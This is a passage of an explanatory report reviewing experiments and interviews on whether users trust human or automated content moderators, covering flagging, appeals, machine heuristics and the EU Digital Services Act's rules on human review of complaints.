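This study was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect. The standard error of the gap between two averages depends on how much the answers vary and how many people gave them. For voice, it is √(1.55²/972 + 1.55²/976), or about 0.07. The true gap probably lies within two standard errors of the observed one, between 0.08 points in favour of humans and 0.20 in favour of bots. The same calculation gives 0.10 for humans to 0.16 for bots on consistency, and 0.06 for humans to 0.18 for bots on transparency.

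Naming a human reviewer rather than a bot is unlikely to have raised any of the ratings by more than about 0.1 points, the equivalent of one person in ten answering one step higher. By comparison, the text box raised the rating for voice by 0.73 points. Whether the named reviewer was a human or a bot also made no significant difference to how likely people said they were to use such a flagging system again.

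However, Shim and Jhaver gave a reason only in the message about the bot, which said that automation helps the platform manage hundreds of millions of reports a year. That justification could have hidden a mild preference for human moderators among flaggers.

Some participants may also have skimmed the message, which appeared after they had finished flagging, and Shim and Jhaver acknowledge that they used no attention checks. Participants never learned what happened to the post, so the ratings measure what they expected just after flagging, not how they would feel on learning later that a bot had dismissed the complaint.

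Still, the result is encouraging for flaggers like P3 and P5, who told Zhang and colleagues that they wanted to know where people are involved in the process. A platform could probably tell them that a bot will review their flag without seeming much less fair, at least at that stage.

### What the same people asked for

Participants could also suggest in their own words how to make flagging fairer, and here more of them favoured humans. Sixty-one wanted a human reviewer who could understand context and nuance, while 24 wanted an AI. Another 17 wanted several moderators, often three, to look at each post, and some of these participants specified a mix of humans and bots.

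Shim and Jhaver consider these divided views consistent with the ratings. That is reasonable up to a point, but among people who mentioned either humans or AI, more than twice as many preferred humans. The suggestions may also depend on which message people had read, since someone who expects a human to review the flag has little reason to ask for one. Shim and Jhaver don't report which message the 61 had seen.

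If all 61 were in the bot group and each gave a rating one point lower because of the bot, the group's average would fall by only 0.06 points, too little for the experiment to detect. So a few people can care a great deal about having a human reviewer without noticeably changing the average.

Most people who made suggestions wrote about something other than who does the review. The outcome of the review and the reasons for it came up in 284 responses, and 137 people wanted to follow their flag's progress. Among those who wrote about reviewers, 27 cared about qualities such as expertise and political neutrality. Nine wanted to talk to a moderator, and one of them suggested direct messages "for in-depth discussions", which is a reason to want a human moderator even if a bot would reach the same decision.

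### Watching somebody else's post disappear

People also see a platform remove posts they neither wrote nor flagged. In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) studied this situation in April 2020 with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each person saw an offensive post, containing either swearing or hate speech against immigrants or foreigners, and then a notice that the platform had removed it. The notice named the moderator as either a man (John, Joost or Pedro, depending on the country) or an algorithm called ModerHate.

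On average, people trusted John, the human moderator, and ModerHate, the bot, equally. They also thought the two made equally fair decisions and had an equal right to make them. When the platform removed a post for swearing without explaining why, ratings of how fair the outcome was differed by an estimated 0.02 points out of 7 between the two. The content of the post mattered far more. People rated removing hate speech as fairer than removing swearing, by 0.8 points in Portugal and 1.2 in the United States.

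Gonçalves and colleagues found no sign that people prefer a human moderator for hate speech. They had expected this preference because hate speech depends more on context than swearing does.

Transparency was the exception. When the notice gave no explanation, people rated the decision by the algorithm, ModerHate, 4.90 for transparency and the human moderator's 4.66. When the notice gave a specific reason, the ratings rose to 5.26 for ModerHate and 5.33 for the human moderator. A platform could therefore gain more by explaining a removal than by changing who it says made the decision.

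A link to the community guidelines made removals seem less fair than no explanation at all, mainly when an algorithm had made the decision. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest this is because people expect software to give them a personalised answer, and a general page of rules disappoints them.

A summary by the Social Science Research Council reports that people in Portugal found removals by humans fairer and more legitimate than removals by algorithms. The journal article gives less support for a national difference, because Gonçalves and colleagues found that only the effect of hate speech varied significantly between countries. That effect was smaller in Portugal.

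Facebook funded the research, though Gonçalves and colleagues say the company had no part in the design or the reporting. A bigger limitation is that every removed post was offensive, so participants never saw ModerHate make a mistake.

In a similar online experiment, published in 2023, 478 people judged decisions by humans, AI or both together to remove hate speech. Again, they trusted and accepted the decisions equally, regardless of who made them. When the platform explained the removal, people trusted a joint decision more than one by humans alone if the hate speech was about Muslims, but not if it was about gay people. This is weak evidence that people generally prefer mixed teams.

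### Opposite ideas about machines

An average difference close to zero can mean that people don't care who reviews a post, or that some people react well to a bot and others react badly.

Molina and Sundar looked for such reactions in *When AI moderates online content* (2022), the Penn State experiment behind Sundar's remarks about protecting moderators. They assigned each of 676 people to one of 18 conditions. The reviewer was an AI, a human or both, and had either flagged the post as harmful or not. Some participants got no explanation of how the system classified posts, some got one, and some could also suggest changes. Each person saw one of four posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a summary by Unitary, which sells moderation software.

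Participants trusted the AI as much as they trusted humans, but their trust depended on which assumptions about machines the AI brought to mind. Researchers call these mental shortcuts machine heuristics. A positive one is that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and a negative one is that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments.

Penn State reported that letting users suggest changes to the AI also increased their trust. In Shim and Jhaver's experiment, the text box made flaggers feel they had more of a say. Both results suggest that people care about having some influence on the review, whoever does it.

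A second article, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI* (Molina and Sundar, 2022), examined how different users think of machines. People who distrusted other people tended to trust AI moderation more, because they saw machines as accurate and unbiased. Experienced technology users tended to trust it less, because they doubted that machines could detect the nuances of language. Conservatives were more likely to trust it, and Penn State reports that the researchers think this may come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies.

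The result for conservatives is surprising, since Republicans were far more critical than Democrats of platforms' software in Pew's 2021 survey. But Pew asked about programs that look for false information, a subject on which many Republicans suspected censorship, while Molina and Sundar's participants judged posts about suicide and hate. A conservative could distrust a platform's fact-checking and still prefer software to the platform's employees.

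Molina suggests that platforms should emphasise human involvement to people who think badly of machines, and the accuracy of AI to people who think well of them. This might increase both groups' trust. But platforms would then be describing the same review in two ways, which could mislead people if, for instance, a human only spent two seconds approving the bot's decision.

A later experiment measured both ideas about machines in 304 people who had just reported somebody. The participants believed they were trying out a new chat service. Software played all the other users, one of whom bullied either the participant or somebody else in the chat. Participants reported the bully after learning that human staff, an AI or both would review the report.

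People saw the AI as both more objective and more rigid than a human reviewer. Seeing it as objective made them slightly more willing to comply with its decision (an estimated effect of 0.09), but seeing it as rigid made them slightly less willing (−0.08), so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Seeing it as objective also slightly raised people's belief that reporting works and their intention to report again, while seeing it as rigid had no clear effect on either. All of these effects were very small and barely distinguishable from zero.

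People the bully had targeted saw the AI as more rigid than a human reviewer, while those who had watched someone else being bullied leaned towards seeing it as more objective. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a bot may satisfy the stranger who flags the joke to Dave but not the woman whose former partner writes "Nice street. See you soon". Shim and Jhaver's participants were mostly in the stranger's position, because they chose from a list of posts unrelated to them.

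### Rating one reviewer or comparing four

In the studies described so far, each participant judged only one reviewer. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) had 93 American Facebook users judge four: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users. Each participant saw one decision supposedly made by each reviewer. Almost all the posts had divided people in an earlier survey. Pan and colleagues chose at random who had supposedly judged each post and whether it stayed up.

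After each decision, participants answered five questions, including whether they could trust the decision-maker and whether Facebook should keep using it. Pan and colleagues combined the answers into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. Legitimacy matters to a platform because it can affect whether users feel they have to follow the rules, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out.

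Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Contractors scored 0.8 points higher than algorithms, but this difference could be due to chance. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of contractors to 0.4 in favour of algorithms. Shim and Jhaver's experiment is therefore much stronger evidence than this one that people see human and automated reviewers as equals.

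Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect. The score was about 7.4 points higher among people whose view fully matched the decision than among those whose view was furthest from it.

Pan and colleagues then asked participants to compare the four. The table shows the share who named each one as the most or least trustworthy and impartial. Some people named more than one.

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
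|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Participants rated contractors and algorithms similarly when judging each separately. When they compared reviewers side by side, about half called the algorithm the most impartial, and nearly half called the contractor the least impartial. A quarter worried that contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and about as many thought one person deciding alone would be biased.

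Although the algorithm was impartial, participants named it the least trustworthy about as often as they named the contractor, and a quarter said that algorithms can't handle nuance or context. Even some of those who trusted the algorithm most did so only if its makers had built it fairly or somebody checked its decisions.

These answers also show that people's views of human review depend heavily on which human they have in mind. Having a human decide is more appealing if that human is an expert than if it is a contractor working alone, who is much closer to the person likely to read a flag. Shim and Jhaver's message promised "our team of human moderators" without specifying what kind of people they were.

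Experts also did well in a larger American study, *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025). In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked 3,000 people how legitimate various moderators would be if the respondent disagreed with their decision about misleading content. The options included fact-checkers, ordinary users, the head of the company, a computer algorithm and a coin flip. People considered panels of experts more legitimate than an algorithm or a typical group of ordinary people.

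Having a panel of three experts review millions of flags is not realistic. Pan and colleagues suggest having experts write guidelines and hear the most controversial appeals instead. Neither study shows whether flaggers would feel better about a contractor's decision if experts had written the guidelines.

### Why people ask for a human but barely react to one

Some of the contrast comes from how researchers ask the question. In a poll, people choose between alternatives, as they did in YouGov's, where far more Americans preferred human moderators than preferred algorithms. Someone who reads that a bot will review a flag is given no alternative and decides only whether this seems acceptable. Pan and colleagues suggest that a similar difference in framing may have affected their own results.

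Another possibility is that participants had assumed all along that a bot would review the post, as P2 did when he imagined a "robot service". They would then have learned nothing new from the message about the bot. But the message about human moderators should have pleased them, and ratings in the group that saw it were no higher.

People may also want a human mainly in case the bot gets something wrong. P18 and P22 talked about what the "AI" misses rather than how fair it seems when it works. Shim and Jhaver's participants never learned the outcome, and ModerHate was always right to remove the post. Gonçalves and colleagues note that people tend to judge algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes, so who reviewed a post might matter only after a bad decision.

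Pan and colleagues' experiment partly tests whether people are especially hard on bots, because its random decisions often went against what participants wanted. Disagreement lowered the algorithm's score about as much as it lowered the other decision-makers' scores. This suggests that people are not especially hard on bots, though 93 participants are too few to settle the question. People may also react differently to a decision they merely dislike than to an obvious mistake, such as a bot finding nothing wrong with a death threat.

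Five flaggers told Zhang and colleagues that bots could ease the strain on moderators, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought bots would be fairer. A person might consider a bot and a human equally fair and still prefer the bot, so that nobody has to watch a killing. These experiments mainly measured fairness, trust and legitimacy, so they would not detect this preference.

The experiments also show little extra enthusiasm for the mix of people and software that most of Pew's respondents chose. In the chat experiment, people's ideas about a joint reviewer didn't differ significantly from their ideas about a human or an AI alone. However, the participants didn't know whether the human or the AI would make the final decision, and Pew's question didn't specify this either.

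### Opinions from before the current models

Most of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Gonçalves and colleagues collected their data more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and Pan and colleagues' study and both of Molina and Sundar's articles also appeared before it. Even Shim and Jhaver's participants answered about a year before Meta reported using large language models to clear posts from its review queues.

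Gonçalves and colleagues warn that perceptions are likely to change as the technology and its portrayal in popular culture develop. Both versions of the machine heuristic could weaken. People who have seen a chatbot explain a joke may stop believing that machines can't grasp nuance. But a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, which might make people doubt that machines are consistent. These changes could cancel out in an average, as the two reactions did in the chat experiment.

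*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports an experiment outside Europe and the United States, with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. Participants judged decisions about morally, emotionally or politically charged posts. The researchers varied whether an algorithm, human moderators or an outside body such as a government agency had made the decision, and whether users could contest it. In both countries, how legitimate participants found a decision depended most consistently on whether they agreed with the outcome, as it had for Pan and colleagues' American participants.

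No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Shim and Jhaver's test with a large language model as the named reviewer. A useful version would give participants the same reason for using each reviewer, or no reason at all. It would also tell them what happened to the post they had flagged, and make some of those decisions plainly wrong.

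## Which posts and which stages do users want a person to handle?

Users' views on bot moderation may also depend on the post. A user may not mind a bot deleting an advert that has been posted hundreds of times, but may object to the same bot deciding whether a comment is a joke or a threat.

In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) tested this by making some comments harder to judge than others. Nearly 400 people joined what they believed was a new social network for sharing pictures of food, according to Newswise. They had to log in at least twice a day for two days, and they saw a comment from one simulated user to another that was either clearly harassment or ambiguous. The site listed the comment's moderator as other users or as an AI, or didn't name one, which made six conditions.

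Participants trusted all three about equally when the harassment was clear. When it was ambiguous, they questioned the AI more than the others, especially whether to trust its decision and whether the system acted in the interest of all users. Ozanne suggests that ambiguity brings back people's existing prejudices about machine errors.

Only about 65 people saw each combination in the experiment. The human moderators were fellow users, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust a paid contractor more than a bot. The AI also did worse than an unnamed moderator, so people seem to have doubted the AI rather than felt enthusiastic about humans. A platform might avoid some of that doubt by not mentioning its bot.

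The experiment may also explain why Gonçalves and colleagues found no preference for human moderators on hate speech. All the posts in their study were plainly offensive, and whether people want a human moderator may depend more on how clear the case is than on which rule the post breaks.

### Spam, slurs and politics

People seem happiest to leave spam to software, though the best evidence comes from volunteer moderators rather than ordinary users. For *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members of online communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms. Asked about the future of AI in moderation, most moderators wanted improvements to their existing tools, such as faster filters and better spam detection. Many were otherwise wary of automation. Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes moderation tools,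 helped run the study and had an interest in finding a role for such tools.

Even identifying spam can require context. One Reddit forum bans self-promotion but lets members share their own projects on "Promo Friday". A bot can easily check the day of the week, but other context is harder to write into a rule. Moderators often read a user's profile, past posts and nearby threads, or search the internet, before deciding whether to remove something.

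People will also accept more from a bot when no human is available. A moderator from an area prone to natural disasters said an "overzealous" AI would be fine during a hurricane, when the whole team had lost access to the community.

Hate speech is harder because the same word can be an attack, a quotation or a joke between friends. For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine online workshops in June 2020 with 33 people from groups that have had trouble with moderation: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. In one case they discussed, Francie Latour posted on Facebook the racist words a man had said to her two young sons. Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, even though she was describing the abuse.

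Several workshop groups wanted someone who knew the community to judge such posts. One participant objected to a person in another country muting videos like the one of George Floyd's killing, which was how most people learned what had happened. Another thought outsiders should have no say about a group's experiences, while a third thought outsiders could learn enough to judge. A contractor may know as little about these communities as a bot does, so these users were asking for more than just a human reviewer.

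Somebody would also have to watch such videos to judge them. One participant had read about human moderators' distress and worried that letting ordinary users judge posts would expose them to the same material.

Context is also a reason to have a person review political posts. Kiritchenko and colleagues mention activists and journalists in the Middle East who said that Facebook's AI had mistaken their posts for promoting terrorism and removed their accounts. Facebook acknowledged that a moderator with "regional and language expertise" had to review such decisions. But people who suspect the company of political bias may prefer software. Many of Pan and colleagues' participants considered software impartial, although their approval of it often depended on being able to appeal to a person.

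*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict, notes that users can object to automation in general or to the inconsistency of a particular algorithm. A human reviewer may satisfy users who object to automation, but may not fix inconsistency, because several human reviewers could easily be less consistent than one bot.

Researchers do not seem to have asked users about satire separately in any experiment. If ambiguity makes people doubt a bot, satire should too, because its intended meaning differs from its literal meaning.

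### Removing a post and closing an account

The closest experiment doesn't support the plausible idea that users want a human more when the penalty is heavier. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about Kim, an invented customer whose online loan application a bank had rejected. The descriptions varied in whether Kim wanted the money for a holiday or a home, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, whether the bank explained its decision and whether Kim could contest it.

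Participants rated the stakes of the home loan much higher than those of the holiday loan (1.70 against 0.38, on a scale from −3 to 3). Yet human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair they found the process for either loan. The data were about seven times more likely if the stakes didn't change the effect of oversight than if they did.

Losing an account may still feel different from failing to get a loan, because a banned user loses friends, customers and years of posts, while Kim is no worse off than before applying. Most of the demand for human review of bans comes from people who have lost accounts, such as the business owners who turned to the *New York Times*. Their cases show how much a ban can hurt, but we can't tell from them how many users would insist on a human.

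Letting users appeal to a person may also not be enough. Vaccaro and colleagues' workshop paper describes how Facebook's software suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes because it flagged the names as fake. Facebook let Lance Brown Eyes change his name back but didn't change the software, which kept suspending others. Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press.

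### Does the chance to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports the first large experiment on whether being able to appeal changes how users see automated moderation decisions. It compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

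*AppealMod* (2023), a study of how volunteer moderators handle appeals, notes that the cases were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the result. An appeal that always fails is a hard test, but it may resemble what many users go through. *AppealMod* also reports that many participants explicitly asked for a human review in their written appeals.

In the loan experiment, by contrast, the right to contest the decision clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness. It accounted for about 14% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Having a human oversee the original decision had no detectable effect, and the data were again about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

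The two experiments differ in subject and design. The most notable difference is that Kim's appeal was still a possibility, while participants in the earlier experiment knew that the decision against them had stood, so people may value the right to appeal mostly until they lose.

The loan experiment had two versions of the right to contest. In one, Kim could contest the decision, and in the other, Kim could object to who or what had made it. The table shows how much voice in the process and influence over the outcome participants thought Kim had, on the scale from −3 to 3.

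| What Kim could do | Voice | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Contest the decision | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Contest the decision-maker | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Either right raised the rating for voice by at least a point, but every rating was still negative. Participants thought an appeal made the process fairer, but they didn't think it gave Kim much of a say.

Participants rated the two versions differently only on how ethical the process was. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may want a human to do the review for moral reasons, even when a human has already overseen the first decision. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so later research still needs to test the idea.

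Participants also commented in their own words, and 75 of the 267 wanted more human involvement, including some who had read that a human oversaw the algorithm. But only 13 said a human should make every final decision. Others wanted a person to handle borderline cases or Kim to be able to talk to a bank employee. Another 47 thought leaving people out made the process faster, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias. The suggestion about borderline cases fits Ozanne and colleagues' result, since both support involving a person when the right answer is unclear.

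### Being heard, being right and getting one's way

A user can want a human to hear an appeal for at least three reasons. Suppose a platform removes the comment "I'm going to kill you, Dave", which Dave's teammate wrote as a joke, and the teammate appeals. If he wants a correct decision, any reviewer who understands the joke will do, including a better bot. If he wants to be heard, a person has to read his explanation and answer it, even if the answer is no. If he only wants his comment back, he will prefer whichever reviewer is easiest to persuade.

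Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people prefer human reviewers in large part because they expect to be able to influence them. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued contact with the reviewer because it let them influence the decision and because it ensured understanding, which is closer to wanting to be heard.

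A reviewer who is open to persuasion may not be good for the person who flagged the post. The former partner who wrote "Nice street. See you soon" could appeal its removal by saying he was only admiring the street. Participants in the loan experiment rated the process slightly less consistent and slightly more biased when a human was involved, perhaps because they sensed this risk.

Participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' workshops often said they wanted to be heard. They wanted to phone or text a moderator, or meet one on a video call. One member of an artists' group said he rarely complained, because "I just never think that I would be heard."

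At the start of each workshop, participants listed the qualities they would grade a social network on. Fourteen of the 33 listed something to do with communication, most often transparency. Only two listed accuracy by name, though 19 listed some form of competence, such as reliability or consistency. The participants had just read about a painful removal or ban, so they may have taken it for granted that a platform should get decisions right.

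Some participants wanted to reach the people who make the rules instead. One imagined a magic mug that would carry users' worries to Instagram's next board meeting. Another liked the idea because the employees are usually just following guidelines. People in the 2020 experiment also used their appeals to criticize the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. When a user objects to the rule itself, a moderator who applies it correctly can do little to help.

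Software can partly satisfy users' wish to be heard, as the text box did in Shim and Jhaver's experiment. *Who Should Set the Standards?* also cites research in which explanations for removals guided users' later behaviour about equally well whether they came from a human or a bot.

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about contesting automated decisions on holiday rentals. Participants wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it and to be told clearly who was responsible. A chatbot could do much of the explaining and help write the appeal, but it can't be held accountable for the decision.

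A similar moral argument appears in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions to a policy consultation on AI. Many submitters called for human review of decisions that significantly affect someone's life, arguably because it upholds human dignity. But few considered whether a review process designed to catch human errors would work on an opaque algorithm.

Offering everyone a conversation would be expensive, and one workshop participant said it "obviously would not work out" for every user of social media. Many users also never appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West in which 230 users had appealed against a removal and 245 had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how, and others expected no response.

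### Flaggers, people who are flagged and bystanders

Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from whose position the participants were in.

| Role | Mistake that hurts them | What they may know that the reviewer doesn't | Who studied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagger | Missed violation | Earlier messages or threats | Shim and Jhaver |
| Person who is flagged | Wrongful removal or ban | What they meant | Vaccaro and colleagues |
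| Bystander | Either | Usually nothing beyond the screen | Ozanne and colleagues |

People call most strongly for a human reviewer when a platform has removed their own posts or accounts, or when they belong to groups where this happens often. The participants who barely reacted to whether a person or a bot did the review were mostly flaggers and bystanders with no personal stake. No study seems to have put people in all three roles (poster, flagger and bystander) and asked them about the same post, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to role.

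Shim and Jhaver argue that flaggers need consistency. A person whose post was flagged may instead want a moderator who considers individual circumstances. If only the person who was flagged can talk to a moderator, the moderator hears one side, and the review will tend to correct wrongful removals more often than missed violations. The woman who flagged her former partner's comment has as much context to offer as he does.

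### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to involve a person in appeals and to tell users about automation before that stage. Under Article 16(6), a platform that uses automation to process or decide on a report must say so when it notifies the flagger of its decision. The article covers reports of illegal content, so users who report a post only for breaking the platform's own rules may not receive such a notice. A platform must also tell people whose posts it removes whether it used automation.

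Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise how a platform handles complaints about its decisions, and the platform may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. Both sides can complain, including a flagger whose report led to no action, and they have at least six months to do so. Small companies are exempt.

The Act therefore lets a bot make the first decision on any post, however ambiguous, as long as a person is involved in handling any complaint. This rule fits the loan experiment, where the right to contest mattered and human oversight of the first decision did not. It fits Ozanne and colleagues' results less well, because their participants doubted the AI's first decision on the ambiguous comment. Telling users about the bot may lower their trust when a post is ambiguous, though it also helps flaggers decide whether to complain.

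The Act also doesn't entitle anyone to a conversation. A bot may recommend a decision on a complaint and a staff member may approve it. This could satisfy people who want a correct result, but not those who want to be heard.

Notification seems to be the weaker part in practice, since the duty to send timely notices did worst in KPMG's comparison of audits.

TikTok, at least, seems to have enough moderators to give complaints proper human review, even allowing for their other work and an uneven spread of complaints across languages. It resolved 15.4 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025, when it had about 3,700 moderators there, or roughly 33 complaints per moderator per working day. Reviewing those would take each moderator about 17 minutes a day at thirty seconds per complaint, and under three hours at five minutes per complaint.

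It is hard to find out whether complaints get more than a glance. The Act makes platforms publish how many reports of illegal content they process by automated means. For complaints, they must publish the number, grounds, outcomes and median time to a decision, but not how much of the work a person did.
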